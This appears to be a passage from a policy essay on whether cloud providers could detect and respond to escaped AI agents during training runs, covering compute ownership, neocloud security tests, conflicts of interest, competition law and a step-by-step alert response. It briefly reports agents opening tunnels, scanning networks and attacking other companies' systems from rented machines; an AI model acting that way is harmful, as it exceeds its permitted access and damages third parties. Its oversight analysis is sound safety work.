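A cloud provider can only contact someone about a run on its own machines. Many of the largest runs use computers owned by the developer or its parent company, and some of the smallest use university clusters or a hobbyist's graphics cards. Developers rarely publish where a particular RL run takes place, so the best available guide is who owns the AI chips, though it's imperfect because the sandboxes can be somewhere else.

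### Who owns the biggest computers

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimates leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

| Developer | Computing power in use, end of 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
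|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those two developers account for 2.93 million of the 6.13 million units in the table, or about 48%. The estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, and within its range the rented share could be from 41% to 53%.

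Only part of this computing power goes into training. OpenAI split its 2025 total roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

So outside providers host perhaps half of the computing power at these five developers. The other half belongs to companies that would be monitoring their own training runs. If Google's cloud staff noticed something odd in a DeepMind run, they would be reporting it to colleagues within Google, much as the ROME alert stayed within Alibaba.

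### What the landlord operates

According to Epoch AI, the three largest known AI data centers are Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceX's AI division owns; a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns; and a site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Amazon reportedly built the Indiana campus for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user.

When a data center has a single tenant, the provider at least knows which customer to contact. Any strange traffic leaving New Carlisle is probably Anthropic's. But Amazon would need Anthropic's records to work out which of a very large number of jobs had produced it.

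Large customers also tend to restrict the provider's access. Leading developers that rent from neoclouds take bare-metal servers and generally limit the operator to read-only access, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds. The operator maintains the building and power supply and replaces broken parts, but can monitor little beyond electricity use and perhaps network traffic.

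Anthropic is now moving further from the ordinary cloud with a program called Anthropic Direct, which it describes in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. Partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the chips inside, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The first of these facilities opened this year, and the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A contractor in this position is closer to a building manager than to a cloud provider, and whether it sees any network traffic depends on its contract.

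By June 30, Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. A landlord can learn from such a lease how much computing Anthropic expects to need, but not what an agent is doing on a given night. The size of a lease therefore doesn't indicate how much access the landlord has to Anthropic's training runs.

Some sites have more than one occupant. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which says the company is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at the older Colossus site. A power meter for the whole building would record the two companies' combined power use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data center isn't necessarily devoted to one training run.

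One developer can also spread its work over several cloud providers. Anthropic has built software that distributes its jobs among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in different clouds, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. If it divides agent training this way, each provider would see only a fragment of the training.

### Small runs

A group running RL on an existing small model may need only a few chips, which it can get from many places.

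A developer could rent virtual machines from a hyperscaler, which is the provider best placed to police the run, or it could go to a neocloud. When SemiAnalysis published its ratings of companies that rent out AI chips, it was tracking 209 of them and had rated only 84 (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025).

University clusters are outside the cloud business. The university's own computing staff run them under the university's rules. These staff probably don't have an abuse team comparable to Google's, but they know their users by name and can talk to them in person.

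Marketplaces such as Vast.ai match customers with people who have spare machines. The provider may be someone with a few graphics cards who has little reason to study a stranger's traffic and no tools to do it. The marketplace could check accounts and handle complaints, but it doesn't necessarily operate the network. A developer who trains a small model on a gaming computer at home doesn't use a cloud provider at all, only an internet company.

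Nobody knows how much agent training happens in these places. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power is probably used outside frontier AI work, but much of that power runs advertising and similar systems, which have no sandbox to escape.

### How well the smaller clouds are run

SemiAnalysis tested the security of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The providers supplied the clusters themselves, so they knew SemiAnalysis was testing them. The team used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes what they found.

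On several shared systems the team could see information about other customers, and on some it could read their data. At one provider, a series of mistakes let one customer run commands on another's machines, which the team demonstrated using two accounts of its own. The software on that cluster was more than two years out of date, and the provider was passing machines from one customer to the next without reinstalling them. vCluster, which makes one of the programs involved, responded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had set up the program against explicit recommendations.

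A different provider's mistake is more relevant to policing. It kept measurements and logs from all its customers in one monitoring system. Customers were meant to see only their own, but the access key behind the display gave access to everyone's, including those of banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records covered chip load, project names and firewall activity, which might help someone notice a misbehaving agent. A law requiring such a provider to record more about its customers' agents would have exposed more of their data to other customers.

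On another cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every machine. Some smaller providers can therefore see far more of a customer's work than Amazon allows itself to see. That access would help a provider investigate an alert, but it would be equally useful to a thief or to an agent that found the key.

These tests covered security, not abuse detection. The team didn't check whether anyone would notice a port scan or answer an email at night. A company with old software could in principle have an excellent abuse desk, but that doesn't seem likely. Together was the only neocloud the team knew of that pays outsiders to report flaws. One provider's marketing staff had twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword an earlier finding.

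Every provider in the 2026 tests either confirmed a fix in writing or had SemiAnalysis verify one within 90 days, though in some cases only after SemiAnalysis had contacted the provider's customers and investors. Even a provider as large as Microsoft's Azure had an outdated Nvidia driver in some of the environments tested. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and has some interest in a dramatic headline, but its findings are specific, and the fixes suggest that providers accepted them.

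An agent that escapes its sandbox on a poorly isolated cloud can reach other customers, so an alarm would be most valuable at the providers least able to run one. These providers could probably manage a few standard alerts for cryptocurrency mining and network scanning, using third-party software. Asking them to store detailed logs of agents' behavior would be unwise, because their weak isolation could expose the logs. It would be safer for customers to keep the logs themselves, even if they contained no trade secrets.

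### Where customers could go

If some providers began policing training runs, customers who disliked it might go to a provider that didn't, buy their own machines or move abroad. How easily they could do this depends a lot on their size.

Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. A customer seems unlikely to abandon contracts like these over a firewall alert. Either side could end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but spare capacity on that scale is scarce.

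A customer this large can negotiate instead of leaving its provider, insisting on bare metal or on a clause that keeps the provider's staff away from its network records. Anthropic Direct also gives it a growing amount of capacity outside the big clouds. Anthropic cites cost and its dependence on suppliers that compete with it, and doesn't mention monitoring. Compulsory inspection would presumably strengthen the case for such facilities.

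A small customer can't negotiate with its provider, but it can quickly switch to another. More than 200 companies rent out AI chips, and nearly all of them would have to cooperate to stop it from finding a willing provider. A few might advertise that they ask no questions, as some hosts have done for botnets.

#### Moving abroad

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every public cloud "region" (a cluster of data centers in one area) that three American and three Chinese hyperscalers offered in October 2023, and recorded which chips customers could rent there. Most countries had no region. Thirty countries had at least one region with AI chips, and China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 such regions.

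The best chips were available in far fewer places. Customers could rent the H100, then the newest, in eight American regions and one Dutch region, and its predecessor, the A100, in 17 countries. A developer planning a very large run therefore had almost no options outside the United States, but the A100 would have been adequate for something like ROME.

The map is three years old, and large sites have since gone up in places such as Johor Bahru in Malaysia. It shows types of chip but not their quantities, which the hyperscalers treat as highly confidential, and it leaves out Google's own chips. The contrast between large and small runs probably still holds, although it may be less stark.

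Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a government can more easily enforce rules on machines in its own territory than on machines elsewhere. A company's contract can cross borders more easily. If Amazon applied one policy everywhere, a customer who moved from Virginia to Frankfurt but stayed with Amazon would still be subject to it. The six hyperscalers held the great majority of the market in every region in 2023, so their policies could have covered most of the market without a treaty, provided the Chinese companies took part. Neoclouds have since weakened that argument.

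#### What happened under export controls

US restrictions on chip sales to China come closest to testing displacement. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them abroad, and Epoch AI leaves this offshore capacity out of its totals for China. Epoch AI found that after tighter controls led to a pause in official Nvidia exports, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power inside China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

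Smuggled chips may have gone somewhere even less visible. One expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought they were probably ending up in private clusters, because a public cloud that openly offered them could lose its legitimate business with Nvidia. This is one person's guess, but it fits a familiar pattern in which rules restrain companies with a reputation to lose while the activity continues among those without one.

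However, export controls are a much stronger push than monitoring would be, because they deny a customer the product. A customer whose provider watches for port scans still gets its chips and may never hear from the abuse team.

### Accidents and malice

Displacement is a serious objection to a scheme aimed at people who want to do harm, because someone training a model to commit fraud will look for a provider that doesn't check and needs to find only one.

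It's less serious when the danger is an accident. The ROME team didn't know its agent was opening tunnels, and a team in that position has no reason to shop around for a provider that won't notice. Many would prefer one that did. The difference can be put roughly as:

share of risky runs still under watch = share at first × (1 − share that leave)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that providers hosting 60% of both careless and malicious runs start monitoring for escaped agents. If 5% of the careless customers leave to avoid monitoring, the providers still monitor 57% of careless runs (0.60 × 0.95). If 80% of the malicious customers leave, the providers monitor only 12% of malicious runs (0.60 × 0.20). Coverage of accidents therefore stays close to the original 60%, though providers could still miss an escape in a run they monitor.

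The 57% may overstate coverage. Even if no customers left to avoid monitoring, the careless ones may never have used the providers that monitor. In web hosting, many of the most abused companies sold very cheap servers, and a developer that spends too little on its sandbox may also choose a cheap cloud provider.

Honest customers could also leave if they feared their secrets would be exposed or thought a false alarm might shut down a run that had cost millions. They would have little to fear from an automatic warning, but a provider that suspended accounts readily would lose some of the customers it could most easily have helped.

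Some developers fall between these two groups. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff kept a run going after a network alert about port scanning. They weren't malicious, and by their own account they misread what they saw, but a developer in a hurry can come to regard alarms as a nuisance. It might not move its machines to avoid them, but it might well favor a provider that raises fewer alarms when its contract comes up for renewal.

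An agent could move to another provider's machines even if its developer doesn't switch providers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from Modal. To do so, the agent has to open a connection from one provider's network to another's, and either provider might record it. So even if only some providers monitor their networks, they might notice an agent that starts on a monitored network, or one that breaks into a monitored network from an unmonitored one.

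## Providers that compete with their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also build their own AI models. A safety alert about a developer's training run could therefore go to a competitor that would gain if the run failed. That competitor may also own shares in the developer, which would give it a financial interest in the run's success.

### Who owns a share of whom

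The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, examined three of these relationships in a 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. When it released the report, the FTC noted that the deals totaled more than $20 billion and that all three cloud companies also developed their own AI models.

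The ties have since become more complicated. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

| Provider | Its own models | Developers it has agreed to invest in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Google | Gemini | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |

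Google competes with Anthropic for customers, rents computing capacity to it and owns part of it. It's hard to predict how these interests would affect an abuse team's response to an alert about Anthropic. SpaceX's position is simpler because it only competes with Anthropic and rents computing capacity to it.

Some neoclouds avoid the conflict and have little reason to sabotage customers, because they don't sell a leading model of their own. But they tend to depend on very few customers, which gives them a strong reason not to annoy any of them. Microsoft alone supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's 2025 share listing.

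### Learning a rival's secrets

The network records that a provider keeps to catch tunnels and port scans can also show when a customer starts a large run or who supplies its data. The provider's model-building team could use these records to guess what the customer was working on and when it might release something. Trade secret law offers some protection, but the customer would first have to find out that the records had been used this way.

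The FTC's study is the best evidence that cloud companies already learn a lot about developers. In January 2024, the FTC ordered the five companies in the three partnerships to provide information. Its staff used data up to September 2024, supplemented by public information up to January 2025. One of their concerns was that the deals give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not have, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). Tech Monitor reported that this information can include proprietary data and development methods.

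That is evidence of access, not misuse. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the information came through partnership agreements, not security monitoring. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, disagreed with parts of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

A better-documented case of a platform using its customers' data comes from Amazon's shopping site, where Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used sellers' data to develop competing products, against company policy. The European Commission then accused Amazon of feeding sellers' private data into the systems that ran its own retail business. Amazon disagreed but promised in 2022 to stop using such data to compete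 with sellers, and the Commission closed the case without finding that it had broken the law. Although retail differs from cloud computing, the Amazon case is a reason for some skepticism when a cloud provider promises to keep its model builders away from security records.

Providers can reply that they would lose far more in cloud business than they could gain by exploiting customers' security logs. Banks and governments store their most sensitive files with Amazon and Microsoft, and many would leave if they thought a product team was reading those logs. Connection records also reveal little about how a model works. If the provider is already a developer's investor and chip supplier, the records may add almost nothing to what it knows.

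The danger is greater for a developer that rents from a competitor it has no partnership with, because monitoring might be the competitor's only way to see the developer's work. The developer would have good reason to insist that the detection software send alerts directly to its own staff.

### Stricter rules for rivals

Acceptable-use policies let the provider decide how to respond to a violation. If an agent scans neighboring machines, the provider could suspend the account if it belongs to a rival but only send a friendly message if it belongs to the provider's own AI team, and both responses would comply with the policy. Even a few days' suspension could delay a rival's product launch, and an outsider would struggle to show that the provider had acted for commercial reasons.

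No competition inquiry into cloud computing has published a case of this involving a training run. The closest example in the AI industry involves access to a finished model. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic may well have been right about its terms, but a company that writes and enforces its own rules can easily look partial when the customer is its main competitor.

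A provider can also disadvantage its rivals more slowly and less visibly, through software licensing. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined how Microsoft licenses programs such as Windows Server and SQL Server to other cloud companies, which need them to serve many business customers. For some of these products, Microsoft could charge Amazon and Google more than it charged some of its own cloud customers for the finished product. It also withheld certain products from Amazon and Google. The CMA concluded that these practices were reducing competition.

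The licensing case shows that a provider can treat competitors worse through ordinary commercial terms, without openly refusing to serve them, although licensing has nothing to do with safety. Establishing this took a formal investigation with access to the companies' prices. An outsider would find it at least as hard to detect that a provider had answered one customer's explanation of a port scan faster than another's.

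A customer's main defense is to leave, but the CMA found that less than 1% of customers switch cloud providers each year. Moving is expensive partly because providers charge egress fees for sending data out of their clouds, and partly because each provider's services work differently. Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for infrastructure as a service in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5–10%.

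Those market shares are a poor guide to AI training, though, because they describe cloud infrastructure in general. The CMA treated AI chips as a separate kind of service that a small number of customers, mostly model developers, were buying. Large developers also have more bargaining power than the average business. Anthropic can already run its jobs on several clouds, so a provider that treated it unfairly would risk losing some of the largest contracts in the industry.

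Microsoft, Amazon and Google could reasonably add that they could still harm rivals if they abandoned enforcement. They can already raise prices, delay deliveries or give the newest chips to their own teams. A false safety complaint would be riskier, because the accused developer could publish its logs.

### Costs that small companies can't bear

A duty to monitor could also help the largest providers by burdening their smaller competitors, because much of the cost is fixed. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works perhaps 35. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, the total is $750,000. That would be 7.5% of revenue for a provider that earns $10 million, but less than 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The salaries and revenues are invented, but any fixed cost would take a larger share of a smaller provider's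 revenue.

The CMA's findings suggest that small providers would struggle to afford this kind of policing. It found that larger cloud companies had lower average costs, and that new entrants had to spend heavily on buildings and equipment that they couldn't easily resell. Microsoft and AWS had for several years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital (the return investors require for funding a business), so they could absorb a new cost that might push a smaller company out of the market.

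Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is a useful precedent. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after that date. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers fell 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

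This is also a reason to be careful when a large provider welcomes regulation. Egan and Heim saw Microsoft's 2023 support for customer checks as goodwill, and it may have been, but Microsoft could also afford such checks more easily than most of its competitors.

One answer is to keep the duty small. A few standard alerts for cryptocurrency mining and network scanning cost much less than detailed records of every agent, and several small providers could share one team to handle alerts at night. Exempting small providers completely would be cheaper still, but SemiAnalysis found poor security at some neoclouds, so an exemption would leave out many of the companies whose customers most need protection. A sensible compromise would require basic alerts from every provider and anything more elaborate only from those that host very large customers.

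Providers would pass some of the cost of monitoring on to customers. That matters little to Anthropic, but a university group might have to rent fewer chips. If it switched to a cheaper provider that doesn't monitor training runs, the policy would have made the group's agents less safe.

### Going easy on the best customer

A provider might also ignore the misbehavior of a customer that pays it billions. Suspending such a customer means losing rent, and if the provider is also an investor, it loses again when the customer's value falls:

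cost of acting = lost rent + (share owned × fall in the developer's value)

After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. If Microsoft publicly suspended an OpenAI training run and OpenAI's value dropped by 1%, Microsoft's stake would lose about $1.35 billion, a loss its abuse team could foresee without being told by executives.

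In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million to check its accounts and another $27 million for other work, mainly consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. The fees weren't the only reason for Andersen's failure, but Congress was concerned enough about them to forbid auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

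Cloud companies' past behavior is mixed. McColo kept its criminal customers until its own suppliers disconnected it. Microsoft disabled services for the Israeli military, an important customer, but only after the *Guardian* published its findings.

The worry that a provider will go easy on a customer probably applies more often than the fear of sabotage. A provider has to do something conspicuous to harm a rival, but it can go easy on a customer by simply marking an alert "resolved". Every kind of provider faces this temptation. CoreWeave had no competing model to protect in 2024, but it would have risked most of its revenue by offending Microsoft.

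A provider would favor a customer only up to a point. If that customer's agent attacked other customers, the provider could lose their business too. Automatic warnings cost the provider almost nothing, so it has no reason to withhold them from a favored customer. The conflict of interest becomes serious when the customer doesn't respond and the provider has to consider slowing or stopping a valuable run.

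### What competition authorities have done

The FTC report was a study and imposed no duties, but it identified lock-in as a problem. Tech Monitor noted that exclusivity terms made it harder for developers to change providers or use more than one.

In Britain, the independent group that ran the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let the CMA write binding rules for them. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the board chose not to prioritize this. Instead, the CMA announced on March 31, 2026 that Microsoft and Amazon would reduce the fees they charge for moving data out of their clouds and make their services work better with others. Tech Policy Press pointed out that these commitments weren't binding.

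The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly to deal with the licensing problem. On October 16 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area, and a final decision is due by February 2027. The same day, it concluded that the two companies could do more to give cloud customers a choice. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA began collecting evidence on November 19 about Kubernetes and the systems that control who can use a cloud account. Many AI developers depend on both, so changes there might make it easier to leave a provider that enforced its rules unfairly.

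The European Commission has gone further toward binding rules. It is using the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announces inquiries into whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers and whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing.

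Neither service meets the DMA's usual numerical tests, so the Commission gathered evidence from customers and competitors about size, switching costs and the companies' other businesses. It provisionally concluded in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that both should be gatekeepers, partly because their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in that choice. The market may have changed quickly, or the two authorities may have weighed the evidence differently.

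The Commission planned to finalize the decision in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). At the start of October the decision was still a draft, and the date could slip. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of global sales for a violation and up to 20% for repeated ones. AWS has argued that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud and that more rules could discourage investment.

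For AI developers, the most useful part of the DMA may be its ban on gatekeepers using business customers' private data to compete with them. Records of a training cluster's connections would probably count as such data, so AWS could use them for security but couldn't pass them to the people building Nova. The DMA doesn't clearly cover an abuse team that is stricter with rivals. Stan describes its rules as stopping gatekeepers from favoring their own products, but the main provision on this covers how a platform ranks products, for instance in search results.

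Designation would also leave out Google Cloud. Microsoft complained that ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" would distort the market, as Foo reported for Reuters. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is a good one for AI training. Google is smaller than AWS and Azure in the overall cloud market, but it builds one of the leading models, and Anthropic has promised more money to Google than to either AWS or Azure.

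### Separating the enforcers

A provider could put its abuse team in a separate unit that shares no data with its model builders and doesn't answer to its sales managers. Ten Wall Street investment firms had to separate their researchers from their bankers in a similar way in 2003, after regulators accused them of publishing flattering research about companies whose banking business they wanted. The firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and had to give researchers their own managers and budgets, and bankers could no longer influence researchers' pay.

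The change partly worked. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to publish negative recommendations about it. A separated abuse team might have the same weakness. Separation would keep a rival's secrets from the provider's model builders, but the team would still know which customers fund the provider.

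#### The same rules for the provider's own models

Favoritism would be easier to see if providers published detailed rules and applied them to their own AI work. The rules could state which behavior triggers a warning and how long a customer has to answer. If Google's abuse team gave Anthropic 30 minutes to explain a port scan, it would have to give DeepMind 30 minutes too.

British telecoms regulation used this principle. BT owned most of the country's phone lines and competed with companies that rented them. In 2005 it agreed to run the lines through a separate division, Openreach, which had to offer those companies the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. This gave BT a reason to fix problems with those systems, because its own retail staff had to use them too.

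Openreach still needed outside supervision. In March 2017 the regulator, Ofcom, fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused a contract term to avoid paying other companies full compensation for late installations. That month BT also agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board. A cloud provider's promise of equal treatment would be similarly hard to rely on unless someone outside the company could check it.

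Equal rules are also harder to write for AI than for phone lines, because a provider can see much more of its own developers' work than of an outside customer's. Identical alerts might therefore lead to very different investigations. For example, Google could settle a question about DeepMind by reading the agent's commands, but would have to ask Anthropic for them if the question were about an Anthropic run.

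#### Auditing the decisions

An outside auditor could compare how a provider handled alerts about its own models, companies it had invested in, and its rivals. Counting penalties wouldn't be enough, because there would be too few of them to show bias reliably. For example, a provider might have 40 serious alerts about rivals and suspend six of the runs, and have 40 about its own teams and suspend two. Even if the eight suspensions were spread at random among the 80 alerts, rivals would receive six or more of them about 13% of the time.

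The auditor would therefore have to read individual cases and ask why the provider suspended one customer but not another whose case looked similar. It should look especially closely at alerts that staff closed without acting, since that is how a provider would favor a valued customer. Someone other than the provider should choose the auditor, or the auditor could have the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had when it audited Enron.

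#### Sending alerts to someone else

An independent body could receive a copy of each serious alert, which would make it much harder for a provider to hide one. Aviation already has such a body. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, in return for limited protection from penalties. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and it has since received more than two million reports.

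A body for AI alerts could work along the same lines, and would fit Bollinger and colleagues' proposal that cloud companies share data with independent monitors. It could notice if several developers' agents were exploiting the same flaw, which a single provider might miss, or if a provider never reported anything about its own models. In the United States it would be easier to set up as a private organization, because providers can share connection records more freely with private parties than with the government.

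Anonymity would be much harder to arrange than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and an alert from a data center with one tenant identifies the customer. The body would have to protect its records at least as carefully as the providers do, and keep its staff from moving straight to a competitor. Providers could reduce the risk by sending only the time, the type of behavior and whether the customer had replied, and adding the addresses only if investigators needed them.

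## What should follow an alert

The provider has to decide how to respond to an alert long before an auditor or an independent body reads about it. It needs little evidence to send a message, because little is lost if the alert was false. It should be much surer of its facts before doing anything irreversible.

### Six responses

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake | Who can reverse it |
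|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the customer | One automatic alert | A few minutes of someone's time | Nobody needs to |
| Require an explanation | An alert that a person has compared with the customer's declared security exercises | Hours of staff time, and pressure to reveal secrets | The provider, by dropping the question |
| Block outbound traffic | Traffic that would harm strangers if nobody had authorized it, and no quick answer from the customer | Stalled work, though saved work survives | The provider, within minutes |
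| Pause the job | Signs that the harm continues despite the block | Idle chips, and perhaps the work since the last save | The customer, by restarting from saved work |
| Suspend the account | A confirmed attack that narrower steps can't stop, or a customer who refuses to act | Every run and product on the account stops | The provider, usually after an appeal |
| Tell victims or a government | For a victim, records of an attack on its systems; for a government, a legal duty or an emergency | Exposed secrets and a damaged reputation | Nobody |

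The customer should pause the training run itself if possible, because its software can first save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and the state of its training). A provider that stops the machines from outside may not be able to save one.

Severity also doesn't reliably indicate how quickly a provider should act. A provider may need to warn a victim within the hour, even if it never suspends the customer. The warning can include the attack's time, type and source address without naming the customer. The first two victims that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a provider shouldn't assume that a victim already knows.

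Standard contracts already permit fast action. AWS may suspend any part of its service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, according to its customer agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026). Microsoft's *For Online Services* terms don't specify how many hours count as "reasonable notice".

Google Cloud (2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable-use policy before it suspends them. The clause was still there in October 2026, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. But Google may suspend immediately to protect its infrastructure or other customers, or if the customer has broken a separate list of restrictions. That list bans using the service in violation of the acceptable-use policy, so Google could arguably skip the 24 hours for any violation of the policy.

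Large customers can negotiate very different terms. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to suspend a customer's reserved machines as soon as it discovers a material violation. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, allows it to suspend service only at OpenAI's request or because of nonpayment, agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control, court or police orders, or binding demands from a regulator. If OpenAI breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is to have OpenAI cover certain claims that outsiders bring against CoreWeave, and it can't end the contract over the violation.

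So if an OpenAI agent attacked a stranger's computers from CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave could warn OpenAI but might need a government order to stop the attack. Even blocking the outbound traffic might count as a partial suspension. The agreement also allows suspension at OpenAI's request, so a developer might get around this problem by making the request in advance. For instance, it could authorize a block whenever its machines scan strangers' computers and nobody at the developer answers the phone within 15 minutes.

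### A scan at two in the morning

Suppose a customer is training an agent on 1,000 rented chips. At 2:10 a.m., 40 of the customer's machines start trying to connect to the remote-login port on thousands of outside addresses. The customer hasn't declared a security exercise. The cause could be the agent, an intruder, or an engineer who forgot to declare an exercise.

A reasonable response might go like this:

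1. At 2:10, software sends the customer's night contact the exact times, the machines and the addresses scanned, and asks whether an agent was running code.
2. At 2:15, an employee checks that the addresses don't belong to the customer, then phones.
3. At 2:25, with no answer and the scan continuing, the employee blocks outbound traffic from the 40 machines, except for the customer's own administrative connection.
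4. At 2:50, the customer calls back, pauses the training and compares the times with the agent's logs.
5. If the records show that the machines got into anyone's system, the provider makes sure that the victim hears about it before morning.

The provider should apply the block outside the rented machines, so that an agent controlling one of them can't remove it. The provider also has to cut existing connections, because some cloud firewalls apply a new rule only to new ones, which would leave a tunnel like ROME's working. It should not block the network between the chips, because the run would probably crash without it.

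A block can distort training, because an agent that can't download a software package may fail its task and get a low score. The training algorithm would then learn from a failure that the provider caused, so the customer should discard the affected attempts. The block also won't stop an agent from damaging machines inside the cluster, or stop a program that the agent has already planted elsewhere.

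Shutting down the machines stops more of this activity but destroys the contents of their memory, including the list of running programs and open connections. Temporary sandbox disks may disappear too. Investigators would need exactly this evidence to tell an agent from an intruder. The customer would also lose any training since its last checkpoint. The cost in chip time is roughly:

cost = chips × hourly price × (hours stopped + hours of work lost)

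At $3 per chip-hour, a two-hour block that idles the whole 1,000-chip cluster costs $6,000. A shutdown that takes eight hours to recover from and loses three hours of training costs $33,000. With 60,000 chips, the block would cost $360,000 and the shutdown about $2 million. Even these amounts are small compared with the damage from a serious break-in, so the provider should shut the machines down if a block doesn't stop the attack.

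### When the provider is wrong

A customer could realistically need eight hours to recover from a mistaken suspension. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that runs other developers' applications, in an automated action that affected many accounts. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in Railway's *Incident Report*, write that the suspension was a mistake and that Google hadn't contacted the company first. Railway regained access to its account within minutes of complaining, but its disks, machines and network connections each had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. The outage also spread to applications on Amazon's machines, because the system Railway used to find those applications ran on Google's.

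Google had issued no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) reported on the outage. By then, one of Railway's customers had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

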